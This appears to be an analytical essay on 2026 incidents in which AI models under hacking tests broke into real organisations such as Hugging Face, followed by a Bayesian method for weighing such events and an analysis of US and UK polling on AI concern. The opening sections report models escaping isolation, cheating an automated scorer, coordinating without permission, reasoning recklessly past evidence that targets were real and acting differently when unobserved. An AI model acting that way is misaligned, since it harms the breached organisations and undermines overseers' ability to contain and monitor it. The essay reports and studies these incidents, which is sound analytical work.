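On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. It described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow test goal. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said that the actions were misaligned and that attempts to cheat were a primary cause. The models rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. They communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Some drifted from their own tasks to seek access that might be useful to the group, while others refused to take part.

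Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI did not realize its models had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterward. The research groups METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 AI agents that had communicated with one another, 700 of which joined the attack. The two groups told *Fortune* that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the automated scorer to accept them. The agents' concealment was aimed at the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans."

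OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but an error had left it on. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. It also noted that its most recent model had stopped once it recognized that its target was real.

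Six weeks later, Anthropic took back part of that judgment. In its September assessment, it added a fourth incident and found "biased reasoning," in which models dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness," a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

The change of view came from an experiment in which researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. If the model had simply mistaken real systems for simulated ones, clearer signs that the systems were real should have made it attack less. But it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, and weaker signs made no meaningful difference. The most recent model had stopped its attack, but it continued in most repeated runs, which suggests that it had stopped by luck.

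Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no coordination between models. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. There was also weak evidence from the model's internal activity that some of its statements expressed more confidence than its internal state did.

Meta and Google reported less. Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company, and it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing firm, according to Shepparton News. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular, and had stopped after identifying the companies as real. Irregular confirmed that the same security issues had led to the incidents at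 other labs. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had gained internet access on their own by exploiting an unknown flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported its own incident on August 4. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, some of which affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That 21% rate is far higher than the rate in Anthropic's own runs, which had only a handful of cases among 141,006. But Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and most of those gave it no real target to attack. Neither figure measures how often the models misbehave in general.

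In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data. Some cases involved US government websites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

### A procedure for scoring an event

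Most of the work in applying Bayes' rule to these events goes into choosing the two likelihoods, and it is easier in a fixed order:

1. Name the hypothesis, including an outcome and a date.
2. Write the new finding in one sentence, leaving out anything already known.
3. Estimate the two likelihoods and update the odds by their ratio.
4. Score the result that did not happen, and check that you would have accepted that change too.

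The first step matters because one finding can bear differently on different hypotheses, which is easy to miss when asking only whether the finding is "bad news". In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) describes how METR's report on research at Anthropic changed his views. He updated strongly toward AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately toward progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

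The next three examples use the hypothesis that by 2050 AI causes a catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. LEAP's ninth wave used the same threshold. The observer again starts at 5%, and all the likelihoods are invented.

In July 2025, Grok, a leading company's chatbot, published hateful posts after a change to its instructions. The observer already knows about Bing and similar cases. She thinks at least one scandal like this was 98% likely that year if catastrophe is coming and 96% likely if it isn't. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1.02, which raises her estimate from 5% to 5.1%.

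The Grok scandal could have mattered to an estimate of AI risk if xAI had corrected the instructions and Grok had found another way to keep posting. That would have shown that a model could resist its maker. Someone estimating the risk should judge the event by whether that happened and ignore how offensive the posts were.

In the virology test, a model outscored most expert virologists on questions about laboratory work. This result affects the estimate of catastrophe only by changing how likely it seems that models can give novices real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The observer thinks the score was 90% likely if models can give that help and 30% likely if they can't, a ratio of 3.

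It would be wrong to apply that 3 directly to catastrophe. Models might give such help in a world that stays safe, because few people want to make a pathogen or because governments screen orders for the materials. Suppose she thinks models can give this help in 80% of worlds that end in catastrophe and 40% of those that don't. Then:

chance of the score if catastrophe is coming = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

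chance of the score if it isn't = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

The ratio is 0.78/0.54, or about 1.44, so her estimate rises to about 7.1%. A poor score would have lowered it to about 2.5%. If she thought biology was a minor route to catastrophe and used 50% instead of 80%, the ratio would drop to 1.11. So two people who agree about what the test shows can still differ on how much it should change their estimates.

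In the 2026 break-ins, models from four companies entered real outside systems during tests, and one company's models did so by breaking through their isolation.

One reason for reassurance is that developers had told the models to attack, switched off the usual safeguards and, in most cases, left an internet connection open by mistake. The known harm was also limited. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the setup it uses for customers. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called OpenAI's case more a story about containment than about an attacker. Newer Claude models also did better in a simulated replication, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

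The case for alarm starts with what the models did once they were out. Reckless pursuit of a test score was enough to make them cause damage, even without a goal of their own. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the written reasoning of Mythos 5 would have persuaded one of the company's monitors that nothing real was at stake. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

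Suppose two observers both put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and think the break-ins were 70% likely if catastrophe is coming. They disagree only about how likely the break-ins were if it isn't. The reassured observer says 55%, since any capable model with orders to hack will sometimes hit a real system. His likelihood ratio is 1.27, which raises his estimate to 6.3%. The alarmed observer says 20%, because she thinks a safe world would have had more cautious models and more watchful companies. Her ratio is 3.5, which raises her estimate to 15.6%.

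The reassuring reading fits Meta and Google best, although both published little. It explains much less of OpenAI's case, where no one had left a connection open, and Anthropic's own experiments weakened it for Mythos 5. But anyone who favors the alarmed reading has to explain why many models stopped, refused or stuck to narrow tasks. A second likelihood of about 35% seems reasonable, which makes the likelihood ratio 2 and the new estimate 9.5%.

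With those figures, a year without break-ins should have cut the estimate to about 2.4%. Someone who raises their estimate after a bad year but never lowered it after quiet ones has ignored half the evidence. This is partly excusable, because a quiet year is weak evidence if nobody was looking for break-ins. One of Anthropic's incidents dated from January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

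### How scoring goes wrong

Hindsight distorts the likelihoods. After an event, people tend to feel that it was inevitable, so they put both likelihoods near 100% and conclude that they have learned nothing. Others remember only the signs that pointed to it. For example, an OpenAI team's observation in late May that agents were using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access, looks like an obvious warning after July. How strong a warning it was depends on how often a company running so many tests sees something odd that leads nowhere.

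Cotra had published her percentiles in January, so she could not later persuade herself that she had expected 12 hours by March. Observers who haven't written a forecast can ask themselves what odds they would have accepted the month before, though memory is less reliable than a written record.

Counting one finding several times can distort an estimate more than any single bad likelihood. If the observer gives each of the four companies' disclosures its own likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 16 and her estimate goes from 5% to about 46%. But the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google involved the same testing firm and the same fault. Once she knows that the connection was open and that two companies' models had used it, she might think it 85% likely that Google's did too if catastrophe is coming and 80% likely if it isn't. Google's disclosure then has a ratio of only 1.06. Gemini's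 behavior after it got in is more informative, and because it stopped, that behavior may lower her estimate.

Later reports about the same event can also lead an observer to count it twice. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, its staff gave a conference talk in August, and two long reports followed on August 26. Anthropic described its incidents on July 30, returned to them on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and revised its conclusions on September 9. If a later report changes the observer's ratio for an event, the new ratio should replace the old one. For example, if she used a ratio of 1.3 in July because she accepted the operational explanation, but now thinks 2 is right, she should multiply her estimate from before July by 2, not the estimate she already multiplied by 1.3.

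Press coverage is a poor guide to the ratio because editors choose stories for other reasons, such as a famous company or a striking phrase. The German broadcaster DW reported OpenAI's disclosure the next day, drawing on three news agencies, under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Grok's outburst also received worldwide coverage, though its ratio was close to 1, while the virology result was known mostly to specialists. The Associated Press report on Anthropic's first three incidents, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), made more people aware of the incidents but did not make them stronger evidence.

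Reporting adds weight when it uncovers a new fact. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported Gemini's break-ins, which Google then confirmed. An observer should count the newspaper's finding once and give no extra weight to the articles that repeated it.

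## What moved public concern from 2022 to 2025

In Pew's six surveys, the share of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life made only one large move. It rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and early August 2023, and has been within two points of the new level in every survey since.

### The window with the jump

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the dates and results through 2025, and McClain and Park add those for 2026.

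| Interviews | More concerned | More excited | Events since the previous wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 18% | (first wave) |
| Dec 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 15% | ChatGPT |
| July 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 52% | 10% | Bing's threats, GPT-4, Google's Bard, the pause letter, the extinction statement |
| Aug 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 11% | Google's embarrassments with AI images and search answers |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 10% | METR's first time horizons, the virology test, Claude Opus 4 |
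| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 9% | Grok's praise of Hitler, GPT-5, the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

The jump was too large to be due to chance. Pew interviewed 11,004 adults in December 2022, according to its report *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, and 11,201 in the next wave. With samples that large, even a difference of about 1.3 points would be statistically significant before weighting. A change in wording can't explain the jump either, because Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023) shows the same question in both waves. Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, told TechNewsWorld that it was "a notable shift in public opinion."

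ChatGPT's release alone is unlikely to have caused the rise in concern. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, twelve days before Pew's December interviews began, and concern was then only a point higher than a year earlier. But just 26% of adults had heard a lot about AI by then, so many people must have first tried a chatbot, or first read much about one, in the period that followed.

That period included several prominent events besides the new chatbots, GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hollywood's writers went on strike in May and its actors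 in July, both partly over AI. Later in July, seven companies promised the White House they would test their models before release.

Pew's totals can't separate the effects of these events, but they show that concern didn't rise only because more people had heard about AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. In both surveys, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard a little. If each group had kept its December views while more people moved into the group that had heard a lot, national concern would have slipped to about 37%. The rise therefore came from changes within the groups, and what people heard in those months seems to have worried them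 more than what they had heard before.

Concern about AI stopped rising after 2023, even though people kept hearing more about it. The share who had heard a lot grew from 33% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. That 14-point increase was twice as large as the one during the earlier period when concern jumped.

Pew's figure fell by a point in each of the two later windows. The first included embarrassing but superficial failures. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian, and in May Google's search engine suggested adding glue to pizza. The second window included evidence relevant to risk, such as the virology test.

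Pew's question could have missed a rise in concern, though, because it only picks up changes from one answer to another. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and badly frightened by 2025 would have given the same answer both times. By August 2023, about half of adults were already giving the most negative answer available.

### Concern about extinction fell and then recovered

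By contrast, concern about AI ending the human race was highest when YouGov first asked about it. It then fell for about 20 months, but had recovered most of the loss by June 2025.

| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned | Respondents | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 3, 2023 | 46% | 20,810 adults | Short poll, after a question about a pause |
| Apr 7–11, 2023 | 46% | 1,000 adult citizens | Longer poll on causes of extinction |
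| Nov 20, 2023 | 43% | 1,989 adults | One-day poll |
| Mar 14–18, 2024 | 39% | 1,073 adult citizens | Longer poll, after 18 other published questions |
| Nov 27–Dec 3, 2024 | 36% | 1,110 adult citizens | Longer poll on AI |
| Mar 5–7, 2025 | 37% | 1,132 adult citizens | Longer poll, after a list of 15 harms |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% | 1,112 adult citizens | Longer poll on AI |

Most of the later polls have a margin of error of about 4 points, so two of them must differ by nearly 6 points to show a change. The decline came in steps of 3, 4 and 3 points, each too small to show a change on its own. The full 10-point fall between the two polls of adult citizens in April 2023 and December 2024 is too large to be chance. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is just large enough to show a change.

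The change from adults to adult citizens is a minor problem, since the two populations largely overlap. Question order looks more serious. On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked about extinction just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity." After criticism, YouGov moved that question later in the second April poll. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The result was still 46%.

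YouGov's published results show that in March 2025, respondents read a list of 15 possible harms from AI, including deepfakes and harmful weapons, before they reached the extinction question. If such a list makes people more worried, the true level of concern was below 37%. The order of the questions is therefore a poor explanation for the low figure.

Part of the decline in concern came from an increase in respondents who weren't sure, from 11% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) to 16% in March 2024 (YouGov, 2024). Among those who gave an opinion, concern barely changed between these two polls, from 48% to 47%, but it fell over the longer period, from 53% in April 2023 to 43% in March 2025.

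By December 2024, YouGov had also changed its weighting to use the results of that year's presidential election and a slightly more Republican mix of voters than in April 2023. When YouGov later asked about "a technology" ending the human race, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned. With a gap of that size, the new mix would have lowered overall concern by well under half a point.

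### Britain's longer record

The American extinction series began during the excitement over ChatGPT, so it can't show what people thought beforehand, but YouGov's British series goes back to 2016. It asks people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. The share who chose robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, according to YouGov (2023). AI was the only cause to gain in the 15 months after February 2022, though it was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

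YouGov linked the rise to ChatGPT and to the extinction statement of May 30, 2023. The statement had little time to affect the results, because YouGov published them only about a week later. The British survey period also includes ChatGPT's release, but the period in which Pew recorded its jump does not, so the two series can't isolate the same cause.

The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at 9–11% from one year to the next, but more Britons thought of AI when asked what might end humanity. This suggests that the events of 2023 changed which danger people had in mind more than how much risk they perceived. It isn't conclusive, because someone could have become more worried about extinction a century from now without changing their answer about their own lifetime.

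The share of Britons who wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI also rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%, about the same share as wanted plans for meteorites. But a separate YouGov survey found that only 17% thought first of apocalyptic potential when AI came up, while 52% thought of everyday effects such as those on jobs and society.

YouGov asked Americans the same question about causes in August 2025, and 16% chose robots or AI. The similarity to Britain's 17% is not evidence about a trend, because the polls were in different countries and two years apart.

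### Why concern fell while AI improved

In the American series, concern about AI ending the human race fell by 10 points between April 2023 and December 2024, while AI systems kept improving. At METR's historical rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of task they could complete would have grown about sevenfold over that period.

One possible reason is that people grew used to chatbots, which seemed uncanny in early 2023 but were helping people write emails a year later. YouGov found that the share of Americans who used AI tools at least a few times a month rose from 29% in March 2024 to 39% in December. People who use AI regularly also expect more good from it. In March 2025, YouGov found that 56% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have positive effects on society and 17% expected negative ones. Among everyone else, 19% expected positive effects and 50% negative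 ones.

Concern about extinction, however, was higher among people who used AI often or said they knew a great deal about it. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used it. In December 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Age may be part of the reason, because younger adults used AI more and worried more about extinction. People might also become less afraid as they use AI while still being more afraid than those who avoid it. A panel study of new users could test this.

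Alternatively, people may have overreacted in the spring of 2023 and then corrected themselves. YouGov first asked its question days after the pause letter, and no disaster followed. That was good reason to relax for someone who had thought GPT-4 might cause a catastrophe within a year, but not for someone who had feared much more capable systems, which nobody had built yet.

Pew's results favor this explanation over habituation, though not strongly. If people had just grown used to chatbots, their concern about AI in daily life should have eased too, but it fell by only one point between 2023 and 2024. A scare about extinction could fade without making anyone feel better about AI at work or in schools. The argument's weakness is that nobody knows how many Americans were concerned about extinction before the scare.

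The third explanation is that the samples differed. The December 2024 poll was unusually favorable to AI on many questions, and most of those answers soon changed back:

| | Mar 2024 | Dec 2024 | Mar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect negative effects on society | 42% | 34% | 40% |
| Want much more regulation | 41% | 34% | 41% |
| Feel skeptical about advances in AI | 40% | 36% | 44% |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race | 39% | 36% | 37% |

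A sample with too many AI enthusiasts would explain the first three rows more simply than opinion warming and cooling within a year, but it explains the last row less well. In March 2025 the other answers were back to about where they had been a year earlier, while concern about extinction had risen by only a point. An odd sample may have made December's extinction figure a little too low, but it can't account for the whole decline since April 2023.

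One published comparison also made public concern appear to rise more in the earlier period than it did. YouGov (2024) compared the 35% who said in June 2023 that AI was having a negative effect on society with the 42% who said in March 2024 that they expected negative effects, but these were answers to different questions. When the March poll repeated the June question, 36% said AI's overall effects were negative.

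### What the 2025 rise adds

The three explanations lead to different predictions about what happened next. If habituation was the cause, concern should have kept falling as more people used AI. Use did spread, and by August 2025, 42% used AI tools at least a few times a month. But concern about extinction had risen to 43% by the end of June.

Among people who used AI at least weekly, the share who expected negative effects on society also rose, from 17% in March to 27% in June (YouGov, 2025). That 10-point rise is larger than the roughly 8 points that chance could produce in groups of this size. New weekly users would account for only about 4 of the 10 points, even if they were all as pessimistic as the average non-user. Habituation may have softened some people's views before 2025, but it can't explain on its own why concern rose.

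If people had been correcting an overreaction, concern should have settled at a lower level until something new alarmed them. Several events between March and June could have done that, including the virology test, Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and its reports of blackmail in staged tests. But people became more negative about AI in general. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, human dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by about 5 points, and distrust of AI's accuracy rose from 43% to 50%.

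The rise in concern about extinction looks more like part of a broader change of mood than a response to evidence about catastrophe. If the public had been responding to such evidence, concern should have risen most about extinction and harmful weapons. Weapons were also on YouGov's list, but they were not among the increases it highlighted. Evidence such as a virology test also gives people no reason to expect less time with friends.

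If differences between samples were responsible, concern should have varied around a steady level. Each of the five readings from November 2023 to June 2025 is within about 4 points of 40%, so any one of them could have come from a public whose views never changed. But it is somewhat unlikely that so many would fall near the edge of their margins of error. An early scare that partly faded, measured by polls too small to track it closely, fits the record better than habituation or sampling alone.

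Grok praised Hitler in early July 2025, after YouGov's June poll, so the scandal can't have caused the rise in concern about extinction. In YouGov's next poll about AI's effects on society, on August 8–11, 45% expected the effects to be negative, compared with 47% in June. GPT-5 had come out the day before those interviews began. Negative expectations did not visibly rise after the two events, although the polls could have missed an increase of less than about 6 points.

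### Young adults and everyone else

Pew's national figure has barely changed since 2023, but that stability conceals large changes by age. These are the shares in each age group who felt more concerned than excited, from McClain and Park:

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
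| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which is consistent with the same events having worried everyone. This was most of the rise among people aged 30 and over. Among adults under 30, concern dipped in 2024 and then rose by 16 points over the next two years. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026. These later changes largely offset each other in the overall figure.

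Many young adults must have changed their minds, because turnover alone can't explain the youngest group's rise in concern from 29% to 55%. Four of the group's twelve birth years changed between 2022 and 2026, so about a third of its members were new. If concern among the other two-thirds had stayed at 29%, concern among the newcomers would have had to exceed 100% for the group to reach 55%.

A single alarming event is also an unlikely cause, because it would have had to worry people in their twenties while people in their fifties calmed down. Something closer to young adults' own lives, such as their job prospects, is a more likely cause. Their excitement had been fading for longer: 25% were more excited than concerned in 2021, and 11% were in 2026.

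Responses to the Pew and YouGov questions also differ by age in opposite directions. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. When Pew asked about AI in daily life that summer, older adults were more concerned than younger ones, by 61% to 42%. Using Pew's series to measure fear of extinction would therefore give the wrong age pattern.

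## What moved public concern in 2026

Americans became more pessimistic about AI between 2025 and 2026, but most of the change that pollsters recorded came before the news that AI models had broken into outside systems during tests. Polls taken after that news found widespread fear for human survival. Few repeated a question asked before the summer, so most can't show whether the fear was new.

### Expectations of harm rose before the break-ins

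Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) lists the first two results, and the pollster published the third on September 30.

| | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The March interviews ended on March 23, almost four months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The 11-point rise therefore came before the incidents, and the share fell by 2 points over the period that included them.

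Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults in March and reported a margin of error of 3.3 points, which accounts for weighting. If the other two polls had similar margins, a change between polls must be about 4.7 points to be distinguishable from chance. The first rise was well above that. In the later window, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The incidents may have had an effect too small for the polls to detect, or a larger one that something else offset. But the polls would very likely have detected a jump like the 14 points Pew recorded in 2023.

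Answers to Quinnipiac's other repeated questions suggest why people had become more negative about AI by March. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, more than any other opinion on the list. The share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. But in both years 21% said AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot, so people came to expect more harm from AI without feeling that it was affecting them more.

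Gallup found a similar turn in its yearly survey with Bentley University, which it also conducted before the incidents, in May 2026. After two years of improving attitudes, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 8 points, the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and the share who expected AI to eliminate jobs rose from 73% to 79%. The share seeing more harm than good only returned to about its 2023 level for the public as a whole, but among adults under 30 it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

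YouGov's polling may help date the 11-point rise on Quinnipiac's question. The share of YouGov respondents who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40% in March 2025 to 47% that June, and was 46% in a poll taken between March 31 and April 2, 2026. If answers to Quinnipiac's question followed the same path, much of the rise happened at least a year before the break-ins. They may not have, because YouGov asked about society instead of daily life and offered a middle answer.

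Pessimism also wasn't rising quickly in early summer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) finished its second round of interviews on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, and found no clear change since the winter in the share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. Pew's June figure, which McClain and Park reported, was only 2 points higher than a year earlier.

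### More people name AI as a possible cause of extinction

One measure did rise over a period that included the summer. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that works on public awareness of existential risk from AI, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts respondents as aware if they list AI or something similar. "Robots" and "computers" qualify, but "technology" does not. Because the question doesn't mention AI, the share of respondents counted as aware is a measure of unprompted awareness.

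Each wave had 300 respondents, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The last column shows the result of the sampling-error test for each step.

| Window | Unprompted awareness | Rise | Rise needed to stand out from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to Apr 2023 | 7% to 12% | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| Apr 2023 to Apr 2024 | 12% to 15% | 3 points | 5.5 points |
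| Apr 2024 to Dec 2025 | 15% to 24% | 9 points | 6.3 points |
| Dec 2025 to Aug 2026 | 24% to 34% | 10 points | 7.2 points |

The most recent rise passes, as does the one before it. The first passes so narrowly that rounding could change the result. For example, 22 people followed by 35 would also round to 7% and 12%, but the rise would be only 4.3 points. The second rise could easily be chance.

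The test assumes random samples, but people who sign up for paid studies aren't a random sample. If uneven sampling produced a design effect of 1.5, the last two thresholds would be 7.7 and 8.8 points, and both observed increases would still exceed them. This adjustment doesn't account for changes in who signs up. If Prolific attracted more people who work with AI, awareness would rise in the sample even if the public hadn't changed. Some participants might also paste the question into a chatbot, which may well include AI in its answer.

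The Observatory calls its method rough and says that some respondents don't take every question seriously and some give contradictory answers. Its author doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. As with YouGov's opt-in polls, the change over time is more informative than the level.

The last window, from December to August, is too long to isolate the effect of the summer. In that time, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic withheld Mythos, and the US government restricted two of the company's models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, so the public had known about any of the break-ins for at most a fifth of the window. Awareness could have reached 34% by June and then stopped rising, stayed at 24% until mid-July and then jumped, or risen a little every month. All three paths would produce the same two survey results. The Observatory's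 author suspects that faster AI progress and the "rogue AI summer" both contributed, helped by heavy media attention, but the data can't test his guess. Another 300 interviews in early July would have helped to distinguish the three paths.

It is also unclear whether awareness rose faster in 2026 than before. It had risen 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025, or 0.45 points a month. Eight more months at that rate would have brought it to about 28%, so the August figure was about 6 points above the trend. But the trend is based on two small samples, and given their margins of error, the gap would have to be about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. The Observatory described the apparent acceleration as more speculative than the rise itself.

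Unprompted awareness also doesn't measure how likely respondents think the risk is. A respondent can list AI third and still think the chance of extinction from any cause is tiny. As with YouGov's list of causes, AI's share can change because other dangers have become more or less prominent.

### What the autumn polls can be compared with

Several pollsters asked about AI's dangers in September. CBS News reported its own survey in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presented results from AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) used its regular poll for *The Economist*.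 YouGov also repeated its question about extinction and reported the results in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Poll | Date | Result | Earlier result with the same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, daily life | Published Sept 30 | 53% expect more harm than good | Yes, 55% in March 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, survival | Published Sept 30 | 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | None reported |
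| Quinnipiac University Poll, source of harm | Published Sept 30 | 52% more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, 33% about autonomous agents | None reported |
| CBS News | Published Sept 18 | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | None known |
| Politico | September | About two thirds see at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | None known |
| AP-NORC | Sept 24–28 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | None reported |
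| YouGov, seriousness of risks | Sept 18–21 | Roughly four in ten call AI's risks very serious (estimated from results by party) | Implied by the headline |
| YouGov, extinction | September | Roughly half concerned (estimate explained below) | Yes, 45% in spring 2026 |

Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest figure in the table, but there is no earlier result to compare it with. In September, 38% were very concerned about a threat to survival. The same share had been very concerned about AI in general in March, but the match means little because the questions are different.

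Politico's result looks more like a risk probability, but "moderate" can cover a wide range. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 10% chance might reasonably call that risk moderate but would not call it likely. So the gap between the 27% of voters who had told The Argument that extinction was likely and Politico's two thirds does not necessarily mean that fear more than doubled over the summer. In Politico's poll, another 22% said the risk was very small or nonexistent.

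Support for slowing AI down also varies widely with the wording of the question. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. Neither result is comparable with the 61% to 69% who told YouGov in April 2023 that they favored a six-month pause.

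AP-NORC's September result is just as hard to compare with an earlier poll. In YouGov's poll of May 9–11 (YouGov, 2026), 71% said AI was moving too fast, 7 points more than in AP-NORC's. AP-NORC uses a randomly recruited panel and YouGov an opt-in one, so the difference isn't evidence that concern fell. The May result does show that most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the incidents.

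They were also uneasy about losing human control of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as a very or extremely important priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In YouGov's spring poll, 80% were already concerned about declining human oversight of decisions, including 57% who were very concerned. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who responded to the AP-NORC poll, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator*, a film from 1984. A poll taken only after the summer can't distinguish people alarmed by the news from people who had imagined machines turning on humans for decades.

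After two months of news about rogue agents, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about human misuse of AI or autonomous agents. Misuse came out well ahead, with 33% choosing autonomous agents. This could mean that the incidents had not persuaded many people, or 33% might be a large increase, since there is no earlier result to compare it with. The break-ins also give people reason to choose either answer, because a model that can hack a company by itself would be useful to a criminal.

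CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults about AI on May 13–15. Repeating its questions in September would have shown how opinion changed over just the four months around the first disclosures. The published May findings include expectations about jobs, which are a poor baseline for measuring fear of models acting on their own.

YouGov's question about survival is the only one with a known result from shortly before the summer. In the spring poll, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, for a total of 45%, only 2 points higher than in June 2025. In September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

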